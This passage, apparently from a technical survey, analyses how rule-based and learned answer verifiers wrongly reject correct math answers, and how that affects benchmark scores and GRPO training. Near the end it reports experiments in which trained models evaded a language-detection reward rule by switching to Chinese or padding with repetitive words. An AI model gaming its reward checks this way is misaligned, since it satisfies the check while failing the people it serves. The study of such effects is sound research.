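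The calculation also works in reverse, which is useful because $p$ is usually unknown. A developer does know the share of responses that the verifier accepts, $a$, and can estimate $w$ by checking a random sample of the rejections. The mistaken rejections are then $w(1-a)$ of all responses, and the false-negative rate is

$$f=\frac{w(1-a)}{a+w(1-a)}.$$

Xu and colleagues don't report how many responses the PRIME verifier accepted, but we can make a rough estimate. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make a million. If nearly all of them had a boxed answer, the verifier accepted about 774,000.

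| | Accepted ($a$) | Mistaken share of rejections ($w$) | False-negative rate ($f$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 69% | 36% | 14% |
| *TinyV*, mathematics | about 77% | 38.5% | about 10% |
| *StudyBench*, olympiad physics | 11% | 29.3% | 70% |

By this estimate, the PRIME verifier rejects about one correct answer in ten. The rate would be 11% if 100,000 of the responses had no box, so the estimate isn't very sensitive to that assumption. Both values lie between the 7% Huang and colleagues found for Math-Verify and the 14% for string matching. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar measurement on MATH-500, where a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The studies agree fairly well for competition-style mathematics.

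The *TinyV* figures leave out correct answers that the rules fail to extract, because Xu and colleagues discarded responses without a boxed answer before counting. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, suggests how large this loss can be. On questions with whole-number answers, fixed rules extracted an answer from only 74.1% of 95,072 responses. When they did extract one, their verdict matched a GPT-5 judge's 99.31% of the time. Some of the remaining responses may have contained no answer at all, so a failed extraction doesn't always mean that a correct answer was rejected. Still, the rules are much less reliable at finding whole-number answers than at comparing them. Testing a verifier on complete responses would capture these extraction failures.

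### Rewriting the reference answers

Both methods so far need a judge, which can be wrong. Xin's audit avoids this by rewriting the reference answer in a way that can't change its meaning, such as adding a full stop or multiplying the top and bottom of a fraction by the same number. The rewritten answer is certain to be correct, so a verifier that rejects it has made an error. The same method can test for false acceptances, because adding 1 to a numerical answer is certain to make it wrong.

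Xin applied 43 rewriting rules, in 14 groups, to 4,990 reference answers. About 3,000 came from existing datasets. Xin generated the rest because some forms were too rare among these, with sets and intervals making up only 0.1%. The audit produced 307,420 verdicts from four verifiers: Math-Verify with its LaTeX setting, Math-Verify with its plain-expression setting, the string normaliser from DeepSeekMath, and a cascade that tries string comparison, then numerical comparison, then SymPy.

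A verifier may not be designed for every kind of rewrite, so Xin scored each one only on the groups that it claims to handle. The share of equivalent answers accepted then ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Xin describes these as results on identical inputs, but the groups differ from verifier to verifier. Adding back the excluded groups, which Xin reports separately, gives a like-for-like comparison:

| Verifier | Accepted, groups it claims to handle | Accepted, all 31,266 equivalent rewrites |
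|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath string normaliser | 95.2% | 87% |
| SymPy cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 42% |

The string normaliser loses its lead because it is not designed to handle sets or unreduced fractions and rejects all of them. The gap between the two Math-Verify settings widens, and they give different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites.

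In the LaTeX setting, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures, including the trailing full stop discussed in the previous section. Xin concludes that the main problem is untidy strings rather than the difficulty of parsing mathematics.

The 93.0% partly reflects the makeup of the test, because half of all the rewrites changed whitespace or punctuation. The LaTeX setting rejected 37.2% of those rewrites and 37.5% of the rewritten sets. Sets account for few of the failures mostly because the test contains few sets, and they would be the bigger problem on a dataset full of them.

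For the same reason, these percentages don't measure how often a verifier wrongly rejects correct answers in use. Xin acknowledges that the rewrites don't occur at equal rates in real responses, but also calls the measurement a lower bound on false-negative rates for real model outputs. That seems doubtful, because the LaTeX setting rejected about 20% of the rewrites, whereas Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify rejected 7% of a model's correct answers in mathematics. Models rarely put a full stop inside the box, as one of the rewrites does. The audit can show which kinds of answer the rules mishandle, but measuring how often this happens still requires a labelled sample of real responses.

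#### Rejections and crashes

The SymPy cascade accepted 87.3% of the rewrites and returned no verdict on the other 12.7%, usually because the parser couldn't read the expression. It rejected no equivalent answers. More than half of the failures came from unreduced fractions, which crashed it every time.

Scoring each crash as 0 hides this. It also makes the verifier look better than it is on wrong answers, since a program that crashes on every set never accepts a wrong one. Xin therefore reports coverage, the share of inputs on which the verifier returns a verdict, separately from the accuracy of those verdicts. For the cascade, the numbers indicate that the parser needs repair and that improving the equality test would achieve nothing.

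#### The tolerance fault

The audit also found that the cascade accepts some wrong answers, because it treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. For example, it accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. Xin tested answers that were off by one for 1,287 references. The cascade accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more and rejected the rest. The other three verifiers rejected all the off-by-one answers.

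The cascade accepted 16% of these wrong answers across the whole test, but this average is misleading because the rate is either 0 or 100% depending on the size of the reference. The tolerance grows with the reference, so if the reference is a million, the cascade accepts anything within about 100 of it. This is a serious fault in counting problems, where off-by-one errors are typical. A simple fix is to compare whole numbers exactly and keep the tolerance for decimals.

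### The effect on published scores

On a benchmark, false rejections lower the score. If $R$ is the verifier's recall and $F$ its false-positive rate, a model that is right on a share $p$ of the questions gets the score

$$s=pR+(1-p)F.$$

A verifier that rejects correct answers can rank models in the wrong order if its recall differs between them, and recall depends on how a model writes its answers. Suppose model A solves 80% of the questions and the verifier recognises 95% of its correct answers, while model B solves 84% and the verifier recognises 88%. With no false acceptances, A scores 76% and B scores about 74%, so the weaker model ranks higher.

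The clearest example comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that Hugging Face ran. Its mathematics test consisted of the 1,324 hardest problems in MATH. The scorer used a format from an earlier project, Minerva, in which the response has to introduce the answer with a set phrase and end with "I hope it is correct." The prompt showed five examples. In October 2024 a user asked why one of the strongest open models had scored so low (ChuckMcSneed, in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*). The leaderboard's staff replied that the model hadn't followed the format, and that the scorer didn't count such answers even if they were mathematically correct.

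The following month, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reported the jump of up to 10 points on MATH mentioned earlier. The jump came from no longer requiring this Minerva phrase.

In February 2025 Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard's scorer with Math-Verify and re-scored all 3,751 models. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the average model gained credit for 61 more problems, or 4.66 points. Gains varied widely between model families. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models almost tripled, because DeepSeek models usually put their answers in a box and the old scorer didn't extract boxed answers. The old scorer had therefore recognised fewer than half of the Qwen answers that Math-Verify accepts, and little more than a third of the DeepSeek ones.

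Even after extracting an answer, the old scorer couldn't parse "100%", intervals or matrices, and it didn't match 1/3 with 0.333333. Under the new scorer, algebra scores rose by 8.27 points on average, which Hugging Face attributes to the number of algebra answers that are sets or matrices. The top 20 in mathematics changed almost completely, and some models climbed 200 places or more in the overall ranking, although the top four kept their positions.

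Hugging Face compared two scorers without correctness labels, so some of the gain could come from wrong answers that Math-Verify accepts. Given the precision that Huang and colleagues measured, such errors probably account for little of the gain. A better argument for the old scores is that ignoring the required format after seeing five examples of it is still a failure, even if the mathematics is correct.

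*Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) shows that the problem persists in benchmarks with questions about images. It changes only the fallback, which is what the scorer does when it can't extract an answer. This moved accuracy on identical responses by up to 22 points. The fallback matters most when there are few options, since guessing between two options earns credit half the time, while returning 0 earns none. On an easy benchmark where nearly all the responses followed the format, the effect was about one point. Even a three-point shift is often as large as the gap between the first and fifth models on a competitive benchmark.

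A published score can be corrected if the two error rates are known. Solving the equation above for $p$ gives

$$p=\frac{s-F}{R-F}.$$

If a model scores 68.8% and the verifier has a recall of 86% and no false acceptances, the model's true accuracy is 80%. The recall and false-acceptance rate must be measured for the same model on the same benchmark, with the same verifier and settings. Applying one average recall to every model on the old leaderboard would have left the Qwen and DeepSeek models' scores far too low.

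## What false rejections do to training

Anyone who knows a verifier's error rates can correct a benchmark score afterwards. Errors during training are harder to correct because GRPO updates the policy after every batch of verdicts, whether or not they are right. The table shows the advantages for a group of eight rollouts, two of them correct, when the verifier makes no errors, when it rejects one of the correct answers, and when it rejects both.

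| Correct answers rejected | Accepted rollouts | Rejected correct rollouts | Wrong rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.73 each | – | −0.58 |
| One | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Both | – | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the rejected rollout has the same advantage as a wrong answer. The accepted rollout gets a larger advantage than before, but the advantages of the two correct rollouts still add up to 2.27 instead of 3.46, about a third less. In the last row, the policy solved the question twice but learns nothing from it.

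False rejections also matter when the policy has already mastered a question. If all eight rollouts are correct and the verifier accepts them all, there is no update. If it rejects one, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each. Because the policy already knows the mathematics, this update can only push it away from whatever sets the rejected response apart, such as the way it writes fractions.

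### Errors shared by a whole group

Huang and colleagues found that string matching rejected 14% of correct answers on average. A verifier with that error rate would reject both correct answers in about 2% of groups like the one above if its errors were independent, and in 14% if the errors depended on the question, so that both answers passed or both failed.

Averaged over many groups, the advantages of the two correct rollouts add up to 3.11 with independent errors and 2.98 with shared ones, a modest difference. But shared errors affect the same questions in every epoch (pass through the training set). A question whose reference answer the rules can't match may therefore never contribute any signal, whereas one that loses its signal to independent errors will probably regain it in the next epoch.

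In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) tried to measure this clustering and found the correlation of 0.53 cited earlier. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote eight responses to each of 24,998 mathematics questions, and four sets of rules checked them. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units or percent signs, 0.47 for fractions, and between 0.66 and 0.69 for intervals, tuples and square roots.

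Part of the 0.53 correlation may come from differences in question difficulty, as Xin acknowledges. If some questions produce many errors and others few, the pooled correlation will be positive even if the errors are independent within each question. A more basic problem is that Xin computed the correlation from the rules' verdicts and the reference answers, without the human labels collected for another part of the study. Those verdicts don't distinguish correct answers that the rules reject from wrong answers, so the correlation may largely reflect which questions the model can solve.

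On the same rollouts, exact string matching left 67.0% of the groups without a signal, while rules that also handled fractions, percentages and reordered lists left 64.8% without one. The better rules therefore gave a signal to about two more groups in every hundred. The gain is small, but this model was weak and most of its answers were easy to parse.

### False rejections during a training run

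Xu and colleagues found a much larger effect on harder questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 5,000 questions, with eight rollouts per question and rewards from the PRIME verifier. They then relabelled the rollouts with the two language models they had used to re-check the rejections in their dataset study.

Early in training, the PRIME verifier rejected every rollout for 50% of the questions. After relabelling, only 35% had no correct rollout. In a batch of 128 questions, the difference is about 19 questions that the policy had solved at least once but that had no effect on the update. The gap narrowed later in training.

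Averaged over the run, about 20% of all rollouts were correct but rejected. The false-negative rate must be higher, because it is the share of correct rollouts that were rejected. If half of the rollouts were correct, it would be 40%, far above the roughly 10% estimated earlier for the same verifier on the whole dataset.

The choice of questions may explain much of the difference. Xu and colleagues picked questions that Llama-3.1-8B solved at most 20% of the time and that a DeepSeek model solved in one attempt out of four. If they calculated those pass rates with a rule-based verifier, the selection favoured questions whose correct answers the rules reject. Developers often select hard questions in a similar way, so false rejections may be more common in their training sets than in the original datasets.

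By the end of training, the verifier had rejected at least one correct rollout for 46.7% of the questions in one run and 50.5% in the other. Xu and colleagues suggest that the share rose because the policy explored new answer formats. But the share is cumulative, so it would have risen even if the error rate had stayed the same.

#### The theorem on slower learning

Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that false rejections slow learning. They measure how far the policy $\pi$ moves in step $k$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

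$$D_k=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{k-1}\,\|\,\pi_k).$$

The theorem states that $D_k$ is larger at every step for a policy trained on true rewards than for one trained on rewards with false rejections. It assumes that the success rate under true rewards rises at every step but never doubles in a single step. The proof also uses a lemma that the run with true rewards always has the higher success rate when each run is scored by its own verifier.

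The lemma is obvious if both verifiers score the same policy, but after the first update there are two different policies, so the lemma is a further assumption. The theorem concerns how far the policy moves, not how much it improves, and it doesn't give the size of the delay or the final accuracy. The phrase "every step" is also hard to reconcile with the group of eight correct rollouts, where true rewards don't move the policy but a false rejection does. The counts of lost questions are much better evidence of harm.

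### Random errors shrink the signal

A simple calculation gives the size of the effect when errors are random. Let $r^*$ be the true reward and $\tilde r$ the verifier's verdict. A correct answer earns 1 with probability $1-\mathrm{FNR}$ and a wrong one with probability $\mathrm{FPR}$, where FNR and FPR are the false-negative and false-positive rates. The expected verdict is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\mathrm{FPR}+J\,r^*,\qquad J=1-\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FNR}.$$

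Let $J$ be the verifier's recall minus its false-positive rate, which statisticians call Youden's index, and let $r^*$ be 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for an incorrect one. If a share $p$ of the rollouts is correct, the mean reward is $\mathrm{FPR}+Jp$. Subtracting this mean from a rollout's expected reward, $\mathrm{FPR}+Jr^*$, leaves $J(r^*-p)$. The separate $\mathrm{FPR}$ term cancels, leaving the true signal $r^*-p$ multiplied by $J$.

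GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the errors change too. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, derive the combined factor by which the update shrinks:

$$\alpha=J\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}},\qquad q=\mathrm{FPR}+Jp.$$

With $p=25\%$, no false acceptances and a false-negative rate of 14%, $J$ is 0.86 and $\alpha$ is about 0.91. If the verifier rejects half of the correct answers, $\alpha$ falls to 0.65. This matches the worked group, where rejecting one of the two correct answers removed a third of the signal.

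Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used the same quantity to predict where training ends up. In the simplest version of their model, the share $w$ of wrong responses to a question changes at the rate

$$\dot w=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ sets the direction. If $J$ is above zero, wrong responses die out. If it is zero, there is no systematic change, and if it is below zero, wrong responses take over. Noise with a positive $J$ therefore changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, provided that it sometimes produces a correct answer to begin with.

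For a rule-based verifier that accepts no wrong answers, $J$ is the recall. According to this theory, the verifier's random false rejections can slow learning but can't reverse it. Even the physics rules in *StudyBench*, with a recall below 30%, would have a $J$ of almost 0.3.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs while randomly flipping unit-test verdicts. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. The table shows averages over five runs after two epochs.

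| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

Learning changes direction at the point the theory predicts. The theory's other prediction, that noisy runs eventually catch up, remains untested here because none had caught up when training stopped after 1,410 steps.

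False rejections also did less harm than false acceptances at the same $J$. Rad and colleagues connect this result with their analysis of late training, but that analysis suggests the opposite. It predicts that the share of wrong responses eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$ without false rejections and only $1/t$ with them. False rejections keep the rewards varied even when almost every response is correct, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation no longer amplifies the training signal from the few remaining mistakes.

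The factor $\alpha$ gives a better explanation. At a success rate of 12.8%, it is about 0.52 for the verifier that rejects 70% of correct answers and 0.23 for the one that accepts 70% of wrong answers. False rejections do less harm than false acceptances when most responses are wrong, as they were throughout these runs.

### Why some studies find noise cheap and others find it costly

Published estimates of the damage from random errors vary widely. One of the lowest comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. $J$ was only 0.2 in that run, and when the rewards for 50% of the questions were flipped, $J$ was zero and the model didn't learn, as the theory predicts.

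Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye reached a similar conclusion in *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (2026), which uses unit tests. Gupta and Joshi report that the best validation reward stayed within two points of the clean run's when they flipped all the rewards in up to 15% of groups.

El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses when they flipped verdicts independently. The table gives final accuracy on grade-school arithmetic problems.

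| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | $J$ | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 74.3% | 65.7% |
| 5% | 15% | 0.8 | 71.1% | 60.1% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 69.4% | 59.8% |
| 20% | 30% | 0.5 | 65.9% | 53.0% |
| 30% | 40% | 0.3 | 62.2% | 50.2% |
| 40% | 50% | 0.1 | 48.4% | 35.0% |

The row with 15% false rejections is the closest to a string-matching verifier on mathematics, though real rules accept fewer wrong answers. Even in that row, the models lost about three and six points. On MATH, with a $J$ of 0.3, Qwen3-4B fell from 52.2% to 24.9%, but Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2 points. Llama-3.2-3B lost 1.8 points with less noise, so differences of a point or two are probably due to chance.

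Several differences in setup help explain the disagreement. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of epochs, and most of their runs used Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its updates are scaled by the full factor $J$. At a $J$ of 0.1, updates average a tenth of their normal size, so the policy probably wouldn't get as far in the same number of steps.

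Gupta and Joshi also left out ratio clipping, a standard part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change the probability of a response. They note that restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy baseline by about six points, so the missing clipping accounts for part of the loss.

The runs also included a KL penalty, which holds the policy near the starting model. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with such a penalty, noise lowers the accuracy at which training settles, however long it lasts. Leaving out a small stabilising constant, their formula for the success rate after each round is

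$$p_{\text{new}}=\left[1+\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\exp\!\left(-\frac{J}{\beta\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\right)\right]^{-1},$$

where $p_0$ is the starting model's success rate, $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, and $q$ uses the success rate from the round before.

This lasting loss depends heavily on $\beta$. For a question that the starting model solves 25% of the time, a $\beta$ of 1 gives a final success rate of 81% with true rewards and 65% if the verifier rejects 14% of correct answers. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, both rates are above 99.9%. The formula treats each question separately and assumes that every round finds the best possible policy, so it overestimates how well real training works. Still, it suggests that a weak penalty causes little lasting loss by itself.

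#### Flipping groups and flipping single responses

The harm also depends on how the flips are distributed. Gupta and Joshi report that when Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of individual verdicts instead of whole groups, the drop in performance rose to between 3.0 and 4.7 points. This seems to contradict the argument that shared errors do more harm.

This is probably because these flips went in both directions, accepting wrong answers as well as rejecting correct ones. Suppose all eight rollouts are wrong. If every verdict flips, the rewards are still equal and there is no update. If one verdict flips, a wrong answer gets an advantage of +2.65. Flipping 10% of verdicts independently affects 57% of groups of eight, while flipping whole groups at the same rate affects only 10% of them. A verifier whose only errors are false rejections can't reward a wrong answer in this way, so the experiment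 doesn't show whether shared false rejections are worse than independent ones.

#### Models and real verifiers

The effect of reward noise also depends on the model, and $J$ doesn't capture this. In the experiments by Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had flipped rewards, although a $J$ of 0.4 should only have slowed it down. By contrast, Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in *Spurious Rewards* (2026) in which completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. Researchers still dispute the reason, and some suspect that Qwen2.5-Math had already seen the test questions. Finding that a Qwen model tolerates noise is therefore only weak evidence that other models do.

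$J$ can also rank real reward models incorrectly. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of two off-the-shelf reward models on a labelled sample, then trained policies with each. One, AceMath-7B-RM, rejected 39.2% of correct answers and accepted 2.0% of wrong ones, for a $J$ of 0.59. The other rejected 32.4% and accepted 21.6%, for a $J$ of 0.46. Despite its higher $J$, AceMath-7B-RM produced the weaker policy in all three comparisons when training included no correction for noise. For Llama-3.2-1B, the policy trained with AceMath-7B-RM scored 52.5%, against 64.0% for the other.

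The error rates may have been misleading, because the wrong answers in the sample were made by changing the numbers in correct ones. Another possible reason is that a reward model's errors aren't random; a rule-based verifier's errors certainly aren't.

### When the policy can learn to avoid the error

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied verifier errors that follow a pattern. They used sums of decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can check the answers perfectly. They added chosen errors to the perfect verifier's verdicts and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps, each with 64 new questions and four rollouts per question. Throughout training, they also recorded the reward from the unaltered verifier, called the oracle reward.

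One altered verifier rejected every correct response that contained the LaTeX marker for opening a displayed formula, which both models often use. Another rejected every correct response without that marker. The table compares these two verifiers with random rejections on 500 new questions, with 16 attempts at each.

| Correct answers rejected | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
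| 20%, at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| 50%, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| All with a displayed formula | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| All without a displayed formula | 85.1% | 84.6% |

Rejecting displayed formulas slowed training at first, but both models ended within half a point of the clean run. The policy first stopped using the format, which made the verdicts correct, and then learned arithmetic from them. If four rollouts in a group of eight are correct and only one of those four avoids the format, that one gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, so the format becomes rarer.

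A policy can't avoid random rejections in this way. Egashira and colleagues say that random noise delays training but has little effect on final performance. That fits the Qwen results, but OLMo ended 13.5 points below the clean run when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. OLMo also lost about nine points when the verifier required a displayed formula, so a policy may not fully recover even when the rejections follow a consistent pattern.

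In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected correct answers whenever a language-detection program classified the response as English. The false-negative rate began near 100% but fell quickly as the models found ways around the rule. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the detector. The models' accuracy also improved, after a longer delay.

The Chinese answers count as successes under the oracle reward, which counts only correct sums, but they would not satisfy someone who asked in English. False rejections can change how a model writes while leaving accuracy almost intact, so measuring accuracy alone will miss part of the damage. Gupta and Joshi cite a milder example, a policy that learned to append a box to its responses to get them past Math-Verify. Developers usually want the box, so that adaptation does no harm.

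The test also shows that a false-negative rate measured before training can badly overstate the final damage, since the worst rate in the study fell once the policy adapted. False acceptances that follow a pattern are more dangerous, and in the same study they stopped or reversed learning.

### When the loss lasts

The policy can learn to avoid a false rejection only if it sometimes writes the answer in a form that the verifier accepts. In the arithmetic experiments, one rule applied to every question, so learning to avoid a format on one question helped with all the others. In real datasets, the accepted form can vary between questions. If one reference answer is "3 hours" and another is "180 minutes", the questions don't indicate which unit the verifier will accept. And very few responses will reproduce a reference like "Any odd number of participants" word for word.

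The extreme case is a verifier that rejects every answer in some domain. Egashira and colleagues argue that training on such questions can't get past a plateau, because they provide no useful signal. They didn't test this experimentally, but it follows from how GRPO computes advantages. The policy may still improve in that domain through what it learns elsewhere. A developer can check for this problem by grouping the training questions by answer type and looking for types where the verifier accepts almost nothing. Re-examining a few of those rejections will show whether the questions are too hard or the rules reject correct answers.

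A delay also lowers final performance if training stops before the policy catches up. When Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiment on the larger OLMo3-32B, they could run only 250 steps, and the runs with random errors or false rejections ended further behind the clean run than they had with the smaller models. They attribute the larger gap to the shorter training, although the model size also changed.

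## Choosing a learned verifier: the kinds and their accuracy on fixed test sets

A developer whose rules reject too many correct answers can have a language model compare the answers instead. The model also makes mistakes, and its error rate is surprisingly hard to measure. One small verifier, xVerify-0.5B, gives the right verdict on 97% of the items in one test set and 78% in another. Much of the difference comes from how researchers chose the items.

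### What the verifier reads and writes

The prompt usually contains the question, the reference answer, and either the whole response or the final answer extracted from it. The reference makes the job much easier. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, asked language models to judge 2,000 responses with and without it. Qwen3-32B was right 95.8% of the time with the reference and 78.9% without it, when it had to work out for itself whether the answer was correct. (The number in such names is the model's size in billions of parameters.)

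Giving the verifier only the extracted answer keeps the prompt short, but any extraction error can become a wrong verdict. Giving it the whole response avoids this, but the verifier must then read thousands of tokens of working, including abandoned attempts. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried both in *VerifyBench*, a different benchmark with the same name, on responses averaging 4,553 tokens. The choice made little difference to xVerify-9B, a verifier fine-tuned for the task, which scored 89.1% when given the boxed answer and 91.0% when given the whole response.

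A program has to extract the verdict from the text the verifier returns. Li and colleagues limited that text to eight tokens in some of their tests. Under that limit, verifiers that reason before giving a verdict, including the Qwen3 models, produced no valid verdicts when given whole responses as input. A developer who switches to this kind of verifier has to raise the output limit, or the verifier will seem to reject every answer.

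### Prompted and fine-tuned models

The quickest way to get a learned verifier is to prompt a general-purpose model. Larger models are more accurate, up to a point. On Yan and colleagues' 2,000 responses, half of them correct, Llama-3.2-1B scored 44%, worse than random guessing. Qwen3-1.7B scored 81%, Qwen3-4B 92% and Qwen3-32B just under 96%. The much larger gpt-oss-120b did no better than Qwen3-32B.

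Fine-tuning on labelled verdicts can make a small model more useful. The General-Reasoner project's general-verifier is a fine-tuned generative verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues built another of the same size by rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model only on its own judgments that reached the right verdict.

#### xVerify

The xVerify models are discriminative, so they output only the verdict. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected 191,600 responses from 19 language models on 24 datasets, covering mathematics, multiple choice, short answers and classification. They sampled training and test sets from this pool, and GPT-4o labelled every sample twice, with a different prompt each time. People then checked every test sample, as well as the training samples that had conflicting labels or came from the harder mathematics problems.

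Chen and colleagues also varied the form of the answers. They renumbered multiple-choice options with Arabic or Roman numerals, generated three to five equivalent forms of each mathematical reference answer, mostly with GPT-4o, and rephrased sentences such as "The answer is B" in more than 1,000 ways. They then fine-tuned 14 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, on the final training set of 43,204 samples.

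#### CompassVerifier

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, reserved human labelling for disputed cases. They started with more than 1.3 million responses from over 50 models and discarded as too easy any that three sizes of Qwen2.5 all judged the same way. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the remaining responses several times with different prompts. Those on which its verdicts agreed went into the training pool. People labelled the rest, and most of the valuable ones went into a test set called VerifierBench.

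This is an efficient way to find hard cases, but it can't catch a mistake that all the judges share. If the three Qwen models agree on a wrong verdict, the response is dropped from the training and test data. If DeepSeek-V3 is consistently wrong, its mistake becomes a training label. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may be inaccurate. Experts checked 5,000 of them by hand and sorted the reasons for failure into more than 20 groups. Liu and colleagues used these groups to write more training examples. They also had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite formulas in equivalent forms and checked the results with a symbolic algebra program. These two additions raised the 7B verifier's accuracy on VerifierBench from 84.0% to 87.5%.

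CompassVerifier also has a third verdict, "invalid", for responses that break off, repeat endlessly or refuse to answer, and for faulty questions. Separating these from wrong answers helps when debugging a training run. They presumably all get a reward of 0.

#### CoSineVerifier

A language model that compares two long formulas without tools can get the arithmetic wrong. *CoSineVerifier* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) gave a 4B model a Python interpreter and a unit converter. If the reference is a formula containing a physical constant and the response is a number, the verifier can write a short program, run it and compare the values.

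The model first learned to use the tools from 29,339 examples of successful use. Reinforcement learning then gave it 1 point for a correct verdict, a bonus of 0.5 if it had used a tool to reach that verdict, and a penalty of 0.5 for a wrong verdict reached without a tool. This second stage raised accuracy from 76.9% to 90.0% on the samples where the model used a tool.

On the hard part of Yan and colleagues' benchmark, the finished tool-using verifier scored 91.9%, compared with 85.4% for a 4B verifier that Feng and colleagues trained to output only the verdict. The tools probably explain part of the gap, but the two verifiers also started from different versions of Qwen3, and only the tool-using one writes any reasoning.

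### One verifier, several accuracies

The table shows how the same verifiers did on four test sets. Math-Verify is there for comparison.

| Verifier | Chen and colleagues, test set | Yan and colleagues, standard | Yan and colleagues, hard | Liu and colleagues, VerifierBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rules) | 65.9% | 67.0% | 76.0% | – |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 96.4% | 93.2% | 72.6% | 76.4% |
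| Qwen3-32B, prompted | – | 95.8% | 71.8% | 70.7% |
| xVerify-0.5B | 96.9% | 82.5% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| xVerify-8B | – | 92.0% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | – | 91.8% | 85.9% | 87.5% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | – | 92.6% | 87.9% | 90.8% |

Math-Verify does badly on the first two sets because many of their answers are option letters, labels or words instead of numbers or formulas. It scored 85.6% on Yan and colleagues' numerical answers but only 51.6% on answers in words, where always answering "incorrect" would score 50%.

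Fine-tuned verifiers score best on their makers' own tests, whose questions and responses resemble the training data. To check for this, Chen and colleagues also tested xVerify-0.5B on a second set, drawn from seven datasets they had not used in training, and it scored just over a point lower than on their main test set. But on VerifierBench it scored 17 points lower than on the main set. CompassVerifier-7B beats xVerify-8B by nearly seven points on VerifierBench, which CompassVerifier's makers built. On Yan and colleagues' standard set, which neither team built, the two are level and both score below a prompted Qwen3-32B.

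#### What the hard sets measure

Yan and colleagues built their hard set by having five language models judge about 1.45 million responses and selecting those on which the models split three to two. People labelled a sample of these, and 1,000 went into the benchmark. Only 291 of the 1,000 are correct, which Yan and colleagues say is because larger models tend to accept wrong answers.

A program that rejected every answer would therefore score 70.9%, so that is the right baseline for scores on this set, rather than 50%. GPT-4o scores only 1.7 points higher, at 72.6%, and Math-Verify beats GPT-4o mainly by rejecting more answers.

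The five models that chose the items were also bound to score poorly on them. When five judges split three to two, two or three of them are right, so their average accuracy is at most 60%. The models judged the items again for the published results and averaged 61%. Qwen3-32B was one of the five, so its fall from 95.8% to 71.8% reflects the selection more than its error rate in ordinary use. VerifierBench has the same bias against Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.

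When Feng and colleagues had three models judge 1.14 million responses three times each, the nine verdicts were not all the same for about 5.6% of the responses. Because so few responses are contested, a hard test set can't show what error rate to expect in a training run, though it is useful for telling good verifiers apart.

Yan and colleagues found that language models, much like hand-written rules, often wrongly reject a list of values in a different order from the reference, or an unsimplified expression. GPT-4o judged only 78% of equations correctly, even on the standard set. Liu and colleagues describe the opposite mistake, in which a judge accepts an equivalent expression although the question asked for a simplified one. Sequences, which the judge has to compare element by element, were especially hard for models without special training.

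#### The prompt can matter more than the model

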